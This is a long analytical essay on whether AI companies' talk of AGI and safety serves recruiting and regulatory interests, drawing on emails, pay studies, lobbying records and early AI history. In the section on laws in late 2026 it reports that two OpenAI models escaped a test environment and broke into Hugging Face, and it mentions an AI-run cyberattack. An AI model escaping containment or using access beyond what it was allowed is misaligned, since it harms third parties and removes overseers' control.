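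In January 2018 Brockman told Musk, “We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp.” He planned to grow OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and there may not have been 900 good researchers who would take a large pay cut to work on AGI. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that the founders decided they needed a for-profit company partly to attract top talent. In a draft of the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said the new structure would let it offer employees “startup-like equity”.

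Some of OpenAI's early recruits may have been attracted by other people rather than by AGI. Musk testified that he had recruited the key people and that Larry Page never spoke to him again after he hired Sutskever away from Google, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Musk was suing OpenAI, so he had reason to exaggerate his part, but Altman had told him in 2015 that even his public support would help with recruiting. Sutskever was an attraction too. The head of one AI start-up told Metz that a company that hires a star also hires “everyone they attract”.

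### Why it matters that the pitch was rare

If Altman is right that the pitch worked because it was heretical, his account is a problem for the incentives view. Thousands of companies employed AI researchers in 2015, and all of them would have liked those researchers to be cheaper and more loyal. That incentive alone cannot explain why only a few of the companies promised to build AGI.

Defenders of the incentives view can reasonably reply that Google could afford to pay market rates and needed too many people to recruit only those who believed in AGI. A small lab with no shares to offer had much more to gain from an unusual pitch. They can argue that if enough small labs are looking for a way to compete for researchers, one will eventually pitch AGI.

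However, if researchers avoided Altman because he talked about AGI, then doing so could damage a founder's reputation, and someone who cared only about hiring would probably have chosen a safer noble cause, such as curing cancer. People who believed in AGI had a further reason to accept the damage. So belief probably helps explain the first labs' claims, although it need not have come from risk advocates. Hassabis, for example, had wanted to build thinking machines since the 1990s.

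The pitch should also lose value as more companies use it. In the example above, suppose the rival offering $3 million starts promising AGI as well. The believer now values the rival's job at $4.2 million and the lab's at $3.2 million. To keep her, the lab must raise her pay to $3 million, which eliminates its saving. After that, a lab needs to promise AGI just to avoid falling behind, and needs something else to stand out.

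OpenAI's recruiting seems to have moved in this direction. In August 2025, OpenAI opened an event for job candidates by calling AI an innovation "on the scale of electricity" and describing its mission as ensuring that everyone benefits as AI advances, without mentioning AGI. That introduction would have been poorly suited to attracting people with unorthodox views, but by then OpenAI had thousands of employees and was no longer looking only for such people.

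### Studies of pay and purpose

The emails cover a few famous researchers. Economists have studied the trade-off between pay and purpose in larger groups, though none of the studies below tested the effect of promising AGI.

The best-known study of scientists is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for jobs and compared the offers each had received. Employers that encouraged scientists to publish offered about 25% less than other employers offered the same person. Comparisons between people can hide this trade-off because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money.

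Stern's sample was small, and scientists may accept some of the 25% discount because publications help them get their next job. But if the figure carried over to AI, OpenAI could have paid researchers considerably less just by letting them publish. A 25% discount on Zaremba's offer from Facebook comes to about $310,000 a year. He gave up roughly $700,000, even counting his Y Combinator stake, so he probably valued something besides publishing too.

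In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach qualified Stern's result. They asked doctoral students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want for giving up the right to publish, and the answers varied widely. This kind of variation matters for selection because a mission that everybody valued equally would lower the wage bill without changing who joined.

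Vanessa Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) tested whether an employer's social purpose affects the pay workers will accept. In experiments on Elance and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two online marketplaces for short jobs, she told some workers about the employer's socially responsible activities. These workers were willing to do the job for less than workers who weren't told. Because Burbano chose who got the message at random, differences in ability cannot explain the result, though they could in a survey.

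In a 2019 study, Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real company and varied the wage and the description of the work for more than 1,100 job seekers. Describing the work as socially oriented increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. It also attracted more productive workers.

These experiments involved small sums and short jobs, and a person who gives up a few dollars for a good cause may not give up $1 million a year. They are also evidence about good causes in general, and a lab could have gained the same benefit by promising to cure diseases or make AI cheap for the poor. The studies support the weak version of the incentives view, but they don't explain why the labs' grand story was about AGI.

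### Meta tries to buy a superintelligence team

In June 2025 Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI researchers into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and began hiring from his rivals. Nine years earlier he had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical", according to a reporter's message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had publicly dismissed the risk advocates' main argument, yet he used "superintelligence", one of their favourite words, when he needed to hire. This is good evidence that commercial incentives can spread AGI rhetoric, but weaker evidence about where the rhetoric came from, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already made it respectable by 2025.

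The AGI label wasn't enough to attract researchers by itself. Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to TBPN Digest's *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression* (2025), the journalist could not verify the figure and thought the packages probably paid out over several years. Four OpenAI researchers joined Meta in one weekend, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the recruiting to a home invasion. Robison thought that some researchers who cared about AGI might refuse Meta at any price.

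Meta also wanted to hire Tulloch, who had turned down OpenAI's smaller salary in 2016 and had since helped to found a start-up called Thinking Machines Lab. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had refused a package from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. He joined Meta two months later. Loyalty to a mission could explain his initial refusal of Meta's offer, but so could his stake in a start-up that investors valued at billions of dollars.

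Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that recruits asked for few people to manage and as many chips as possible. Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that progress depended mostly on running large experiments quickly. If researchers choose the lab with the most computing power, AGI claims may attract them indirectly, by persuading investors to pay for the chips.

### AGI or safety

Plenty of people could have thought of building AGI without the risk advocates. But recruits would have been much less likely to choose a lab for its promise to prevent a catastrophe if nobody had persuaded them that one was possible. It therefore matters whether researchers joined labs because of AGI or because of safety.

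In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer listed safety and the good of humanity among the motives people had attributed to OpenAI, then asked Altman for his own. Altman began with building AGI. But AGI can't have been the only attraction for his early recruits, because DeepMind had been working towards it since 2010 and was offering them more money. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that people were saying DeepMind's offers “unfortunately dont have ‘do the right thing’ on their side”.

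Doing the right thing could mean something other than preventing extinction. Metz described OpenAI's recruiting message in 2018 as a promise to share its work and to avoid creating technology that could endanger people. A recruit might have liked the promise to share and ignored the one about danger. OpenAI's launch statement doesn't mention extinction, and an idealist who had never heard of Bostrom could still have preferred an open non-profit to Google.

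The most worried people were slower to join. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, all researchers concerned with AI safety, attended the 2015 dinner where the founders discussed the idea for OpenAI. Brockman writes that the conversation was mostly about what kind of organisation could ensure that AI was beneficial. OpenAI did not list any of the three among its founding members that December, but all of them later worked there.

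Once OpenAI had hired safety researchers, it had a reason to keep them happy. In January 2018 Altman was considering raising money through an *initial coin offering*, the sale of a new cryptocurrency. He told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the idea and that it was "really important we get buy-in" from the staff. OpenAI dropped the plan, which Musk also opposed. A company in this position may talk about safety partly because its employees expect it. This commercial incentive would not exist if AI risk advocates had never persuaded those employees.

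AGI and safety are also hard to separate because people tend to take both seriously or neither. In their September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman complained about experts who dismissed AI safety because they “don’t really believe that they’ll build AGI”. If they were right, a company that recruits by talking about AGI will also attract people likely to worry about it, even if the company never mentions the danger.

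Movement between labs is a better test, because frontier labs work on similar technology but differ more in their reputation for safety. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed at least two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Amodei said that many of his staff had turned down Meta, and that Meta was trying to buy belief in the mission, which could not be bought.

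We would expect this if safety attracts researchers beyond the appeal of AGI. But Anthropic was also a young company whose shares were rising quickly, and many engineers liked its coding tools. DeepMind, which belongs to an advertising company, did almost as well. The eight-to-one ratio is also misleading without the sizes of the two companies, because the larger one has more people who could leave.

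Individual departures can be more informative when the person leaving gives something up. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complained that the company was putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later let him keep them. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. These people cared more about safety than about their pay, but they were specialists in the subject and a tiny fraction of the workforce.

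OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Wang reports that Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, testified that he had been concerned about keeping a safe environment for developing AI. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They had several possible motives. Most knew little about the board's reasons, many were loyal to Altman, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, depended on its survival. But Microsoft had promised them jobs continuing the same research, so they could threaten to leave without giving up on AGI.

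## Whether AGI claims help companies with regulation

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to set up an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before a model's release. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's stated mission was to build AGI throughout this period, so the mission alone can't explain why its requests changed.

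### Four ways to profit

Claims about AGI could help a company with regulation in at least four ways.

Claims about AGI could help an AI company gain a *moat*, an obstacle that protects it from competitors. If officials believe that advanced AI is too dangerous for just anyone to build, they may require licences and tests that a rich company can afford and a small one can't. This would be a form of *regulatory capture*, in which rules serve the firms they should restrain.

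AI companies could benefit if AGI claims distract regulators. Officials who focus on the risk that AI might one day kill everyone have less time for copyright, biased software and monopoly, where new rules would reduce companies' profits now.

American AI companies could gain if politicians see AGI as a race with China. Politicians who think AGI will decide which country dominates the century may give these companies cheap power, quick permits and freedom from rules that slow them down.

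Finally, a company could gain a role as an expert adviser to officials. Those who take the danger of AGI seriously need advice from people who understand it, and many of those people work for AI companies.

| | What the company should tell officials | What it should lobby for | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moat | AI is dangerous in the wrong hands | Licences, costly tests, limits on open models | Smaller rivals and their customers |
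| Distraction | The danger that matters is extinction | Rules for future systems, few for today's products | People whom today's products harm |
| Race | The danger is delay | Subsidies, fewer state laws, free use of copyrighted text | Taxpayers, and people who wanted the rules |
| Expert's seat | Only people who build AI understand it | Standards that companies help to write | The public, if the standards are lax |

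(An *open model* is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download and adapt.)

A company that wants regulation to keep out competitors needs officials to fear the technology enough to restrict who may build it, while one that wants help in a race needs them to fear delay more. A critic can say that OpenAI wants to keep out competitors if it asks for licences, and that it wants to race without interference if it opposes them. "Positioning for regulation" therefore explains very little unless the critic specifies which advantage the company wants.

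### The accusation and the replies

Most of the public accusations are that AI companies want regulation to protect them from competitors. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and once taught Altman, said that some large companies did not want to compete with open-source AI and so were “creating fear of AI leading to human extinction”. Business Insider reports that he called this fear a weapon for lobbyists and warned that it could lead to licensing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of “attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry”, according to Futurism.

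Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported such laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from them because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen counted AI executives among the bootleggers, saying they would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

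Andreessen's analogy fits poorly with the incentives view. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but they didn't start the campaign for it, and without the Baptists they would have had no law to exploit. If AI executives are bootleggers, somebody else had to make the moral case first, and Andreessen assigns that role to the risk advocates.

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI in a post as a “real and mysterious creature”. Sacks replied that Anthropic was “running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering” (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a “state regulatory frenzy” that was hurting start-ups. A month later, Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI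 had carried out almost by itself, and a senator called for tougher rules. LeCun then accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians. The Decoder reports that he thought the aim was to shut out open-source competitors.

Several of the accusers had something to gain too. LeCun's employer gave its models away, and Andreessen and Sacks invested in start-ups. Having something to gain doesn't make them wrong, or make Altman wrong about the danger.

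Geoffrey Hinton told Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat from AI. This is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't show that they never exploit it. In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark calls Sacks's attack “perplexing” and says that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week after the attack, Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), in which he wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be “a matter of policy over politics” (quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). He also pointed out that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense.

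### Who is on the wrong side of the moat

Sacks had not changed his mind by August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open models. One can check this argument against the laws Anthropic supported.

The main one is SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, which Anthropic endorsed before it passed. It mainly requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in most cases and within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

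Suppose complying with a law like this costs every company $50 million a year, probably far more than SB 53 itself costs. The revenue figure for OpenAI is its annualized revenue in early 2026, and the other two companies are invented.

| Company | Cost as share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law covers only firms above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $24 billion in revenue | 0.2% | 0.2% |
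| A challenger with $600 million | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| A start-up with $50 million | 100% | Nothing |

A law without a threshold would ruin a start-up, as Ng and Sacks fear. The threshold in SB 53 spares start-ups that burden and leaves the heaviest burden on challengers that are about to catch up with the largest labs. So the charge that Anthropic used SB 53 to crush start-ups looks wrong, but the weaker charge that such laws protect the largest labs from these challengers still stands.

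Laws can also help one large company against another. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring such a policy would mean less new work for it than for a rival without one. This version of the accusation of regulatory capture fits Anthropic's lobbying better than Sacks's does. But a company that believed in the danger would also write a safety policy early and then want its rivals to have one, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from its support for SB 53.

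A revenue threshold can also miss dangerous companies. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no revenue, so it would escape the duties that apply only above $500 million.

### What companies said and what they lobbied for

*AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (The Star, December 2023) described technology leaders as calling for regulation while lobbying hard for the new rules to favour them. OpenAI is the best-documented example.

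In September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a paper about their planned AI Act. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published its contents in June 2023. The Act would place heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that its text generator GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though customers could use it for high-risk purposes. It did not want officials to treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default, and the text that the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not treat it that way. In May 2023, about a week after Altman asked the Senate to introduce licences for AI, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat.

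The two requests could be consistent. Altman wanted licences only for models above some level of capability, and he told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. He may have thought that GPT-3 was harmless and that later models would not be. But OpenAI resisted the rules that were about to apply to its products, and welcomed rules that did not exist and that Congress was unlikely to pass soon. A company could do that to look responsible while giving up little.

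California's SB 1047, a bill of the second kind that came close to becoming law, would have required safety precautions for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who by then owned a frontier lab, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard to whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

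Three of the largest AI labs opposed SB 1047, which is fairly strong evidence against the theory that they wanted strict rules to keep competitors out. The bill should have appealed to any frontier lab with that goal, since few other companies could spend $100 million on training a model. The labs may have thought the bill would hurt them more than it would hurt smaller companies.

OpenAI's lobbying in March 2025 fits the race much better. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI replied that America had to stay ahead of China. It proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government, and said the government should protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It promised Americans the freedom to benefit from AGI, protected from both autocrats and “layers of laws and bureaucracy”. It also called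 the Chinese lab DeepSeek state-controlled and suggested restrictions on Chinese models. A company can combine the race and the moat by asking for light rules at home and heavy ones for foreign rivals.

Later that year OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. In a public letter to Newsom it made the moat argument itself, warning that large firms could absorb the cost of complying with many state laws but that “early-stage teams often cannot”. In August 2026 it asked California to make the same law stricter by requiring monitoring of models during training and tighter security. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that these requirements could also become a moat. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told him that such rules might both protect OpenAI from competitors and be necessary.

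Anthropic's record is more consistent. In June 2025, when Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei opposed the plan in The New York Times and asked for a federal transparency law instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he supported his case with an internal test of Anthropic's newest model. By citing it, he claimed the role of expert, since only Anthropic could have run that test before the model's release, but he also gave the public bad news about a product he was trying to sell.

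By the summer of 2026, the heads of the large companies were publishing long essays on what to do about AI. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes them as competing theories of danger. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI. Amodei feared that powerful capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Altman wanted to keep the benefits of open models but add an emergency brake for the most advanced ones. Each theory suits its holder's business. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI, Meta has given models away, and Anthropic keeps its models closed. This is good evidence that commercial interests affect which danger an executive emphasises. It doesn't show that Amodei's concern came from those interests, because he was worried about AI safety before he had a company.

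### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The distraction theory is true only if companies benefit when officials think about AGI instead of present harms and talk about AGI makes officials think less about those harms.

*AGI Hype*, a post on a forum popular with AI risk advocates, argues that the AI industry should want officials to concentrate on AGI rather than today's AI. It compares four possible futures, in which AGI either arrives or doesn't, and the rules cover either AGI or today's AI. If AGI arrives, nobody can say which rules would be better for the industry. If it doesn't, rules about today's AI would limit the industry's power, while rules about AGI would leave it free to profit from ordinary products.

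The post's weakest claim is that AGI rules would burden the industry little if AGI never came. A rule that makes labs test and monitor their most capable models would delay those models whether or not they turned out to be AGI. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its own stricter safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The post also acknowledges that talk of AGI often increases support for regulation, though it predicts that rivalry with China will outweigh this effect in practice.

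Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people worry less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

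Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, uncertain |
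| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36, uncertain (May) | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (May) | +0.11, no clear effect |

"Uncertain" means that the effect could easily be chance, given that Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. The headlines reliably made people more worried about existential harm but did not reliably make them less worried about immediate harm. In February, they made people slightly more worried about immediate harm. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

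Only the 0.42-point drop in May supports the distraction theory, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger June experiment found a small rise instead. Its published P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's would be surprising.

These experiments are good evidence about how ordinary readers feel a few minutes after seeing headlines, but much weaker evidence about politicians. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee has limited staff and can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

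California offers some evidence that arguing about catastrophic AI doesn't keep legislators from regulating present harms. On 31 August 2026, the last day of the session, the state's legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes laws on data brokers, AI auditing and children's use of chatbots, and one that stops employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislators had spent three years arguing about catastrophic AI, and they might have passed even more of these laws without that argument.

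*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions other links in the theory, in which some critics say that talk of extinction causes hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction. It also notes that companies talk about immediate harms, at least those that could damage their brands. However, it accepts that executives could well distract officials from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, which they can do without mentioning extinction.

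### Laws and promises in late 2026

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 9 September OpenAI took a new position, calling for binding national rules and asking Congress to act before it adjourned (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger security and mandatory reports of serious incidents. These proposals overlap considerably with what Europe's AI Act already requires of the largest models.

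OpenAI wanted these rules to apply to “the handful of well-resourced laboratories” at the frontier, and to exempt start-ups, small developers and most open models. That is almost the opposite of what Ng's version of the moat argument predicts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others would bear the cost directly, and their customers would bear it indirectly. The next company to reach the frontier would face a heavier cost relative to its size. Since the rules would depend on what a model can do, they could also apply to a lab with no revenue, like Safe Superintelligence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had already said in July that the people lobbying hardest for regulation were those with the most money and computing power, and that a complex certification process would be much harder for start-ups to get through. The effect on start-ups therefore depends largely on whether Congress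 would keep the exemption.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, would also give companies a role as expert advisers. It would make CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, the main federal institution for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that there is no agreed way to measure the most serious dangers, and that the blueprint leaves CAISI to work one out later with the companies it evaluates. The blueprint also doesn't define “severe risk”, although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. Officials probably couldn't design such tests without help from the labs, which have the models and most of the people who understand them, but a company that helps define severe risk can do so in a way that excludes its own model.

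The June plan also differed from Altman's 2023 proposal for an agency that could take licences away. OpenAI wanted the government to test models before their release but not to decide whether companies could release them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026).

On the day of its September statement, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, and Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, within hours. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, keep their reports for ten years and stay independent of the companies they audit. SB 813 lets the state designate approved auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires developers to get an audit. A developer that gets one may be able to reduce its legal liability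 if its system harms somebody.

Auditors therefore bear most of the direct burden of these two laws, and OpenAI could support them without taking on any new duty. People who sue over harm from an audited system might also be worse off, if the audit makes it harder for them to win. A small developer that can't pay for an audit would miss out on the protection. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a patchwork of state and national standards. OpenAI's support is consistent with a sincere wish for outside scrutiny, but it is poor evidence of one because the laws required so little of the company. Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward and to consider placing auditors inside frontier labs, which would put a greater burden on the labs.

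OpenAI's endorsement of SB 1119 the same day is better evidence against the distraction theory. The bill makes companies that offer companion chatbots check users' ages, assess risks to children and pay for independent audits. OpenAI runs a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so it was supporting a rule on a present harm that would apply to its own industry. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four bills.

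Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development “demands more than voluntary commitments”. Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed it. Each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves.

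The signatories pay for all this, but they also decide how much to spend. If their controls fail, others bear much of the damage, as Hugging Face did in July. Companies that didn't sign could also end up paying later. According to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it “may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations”. If Congress did that, other companies would have to follow rules first drafted by six large ones.

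Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms suit companies that present AI as a race and themselves as the experts on it. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. His White House used the word from Bostrom's title to celebrate American industry, which suggests that a politician can adopt the advocates' vocabulary without accepting their conclusion.

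OpenAI's defence is that it never offered voluntary standards as a substitute for law. Lehane had proposed a voluntary effort in the same statement, as a first step that would “complement—not replace” mandatory rules. This fairly answers the charge of hypocrisy. But the accord also gave legislators who did not want to pass a law a reason to wait, and OpenAI must have known it would.

### Reasons to keep quiet

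A company that says it is building something dangerous invites the government to stop it. Suppose that a public warning raises the chance of strict regulation from 10% to 20%, and that such regulation would cost the company $5 billion in lost profits. These numbers are invented. The warning then costs it $500 million on average:

expected cost = (0.20 − 0.10) × $5 billion = $500 million

The company comes out ahead only if it gains more than it loses, whether through protection from competitors, the trust of customers and officials, or recruits who care about safety. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a great deal to lose, unlike a small lab with few sales. Pure self-interest would seem to favour talking about the race and the benefits of AGI without mentioning the danger.

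Warnings have caused political trouble for Anthropic. Sacks targeted the company over them while he was advising the White House on AI. Fortune reports that another critic blamed Amodei for the public's very negative view of AI, which has fed opposition to new data centres, and wanted him to present a more positive image. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic's warnings contributed to that decision, they directly reduced its sales.

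Anthropic's warnings under a hostile administration are therefore better evidence of belief than OpenAI's call for licences in 2023, when senators of both parties praised Altman for asking. The warnings may still have helped Anthropic's business by pleasing its employees and reassuring its customers. But they were a poor way to win over the government of the day, and a company that wanted only political favour would have done better to talk about China.

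OpenAI's warnings since July 2026 are weaker evidence about its motives, because once its models had broken into another company, reporters and legislators were going to ask about the danger even if OpenAI didn't mention it.

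## Whether firms and fields without risk advocates make the same claims

OpenAI and Anthropic can't show what an AI company would claim if there were no risk advocates, because their founders had read or met the advocates. The closest available comparisons are people who promoted AI before the advocates organised, companies with other expensive technologies, and AI companies with weaker ties to the advocates.

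Each comparison controls for something different. Before 2000, AI researchers promoted much the same idea as OpenAI without an organised movement around them, but they mostly sought money from governments and foundations rather than venture investors. Makers of self-driving cars and quantum computers pitched narrower products to the same kinds of investors as OpenAI in the same years. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba sell the same technology in the same market, but they adopted AGI as a goal after OpenAI made it famous.

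If commercial incentives explain every part of AGI rhetoric, firms and fields without risk advocates should make all five kinds of claim. They should not warn of extinction if those warnings depended on the advocates.

### A name on a grant application

In June 1973 John McCarthy said in a televised debate that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study. His opponent was James Lighthill, a mathematician whose report to the British government had just criticised the field. According to AIAI, University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV* (2017), the other speakers were Donald Michie and Richard Gregory, who had helped found Edinburgh's machine intelligence department.

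In the rest of the remark, McCarthy gave a reason for the name besides salesmanship. He explained that he and Claude Shannon had earlier collected papers under the title "automata studies", because Shannon thought "artificial intelligence" was too flashy. McCarthy was disappointed that most of the papers really were about automata, so he decided to name his actual goal, human-level intelligence, next time. The name was therefore partly a way to attract the right researchers, as "just come build AGI" was for Altman sixty years later.

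In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe the name "artificial intelligence" as a provocative label meant to attract attention and funding. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on the name as a brand, the historian Haigh quotes McCarthy's own writing, which gives another motive. McCarthy wanted to escape the rival field of cybernetics so that he would not have to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

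Documents from the time support the part about money. The Oxford English Dictionary's first recorded use of "artificial intelligence" is in the grant application, which McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in the summer of 1955, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. McCarthy hoped to have a model of a thinking machine nearly ready for programming by the following summer. But even with the new name, the Rockefeller Foundation gave only half of the $14,000 he asked for, Hertog reports in Dartmouth College's alumni magazine.

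Companies were selling machines as brains even earlier. From 1955 Americans could buy an "Electronic Brain" kit made of switches and lights, and Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* reports that the economist Herbert Simon built one sold by mail order as a "genuine brain machine". The sellers of these kits had no investors to impress and no theory of superintelligence, but they knew that calling the kits brains would help sell them.

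### Forecasts of thinking machines

Simon soon made larger claims himself. In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, he said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that, in a "visible future", they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), which quotes the speech, remarks on how much the two men expected within about ten years. They forecast, for example, that a computer would be world chess champion by then, but it took forty years.

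In 1960 Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". That is slightly more ambitious than AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it.

Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, which the Air Force largely funded, and by the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency was paying for much of the field. Money was at stake, but Simon may simply have been wrong. Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of early forecasts suggests that some researchers may also have been optimistic because they expected to find out fairly easily how the human mind works.

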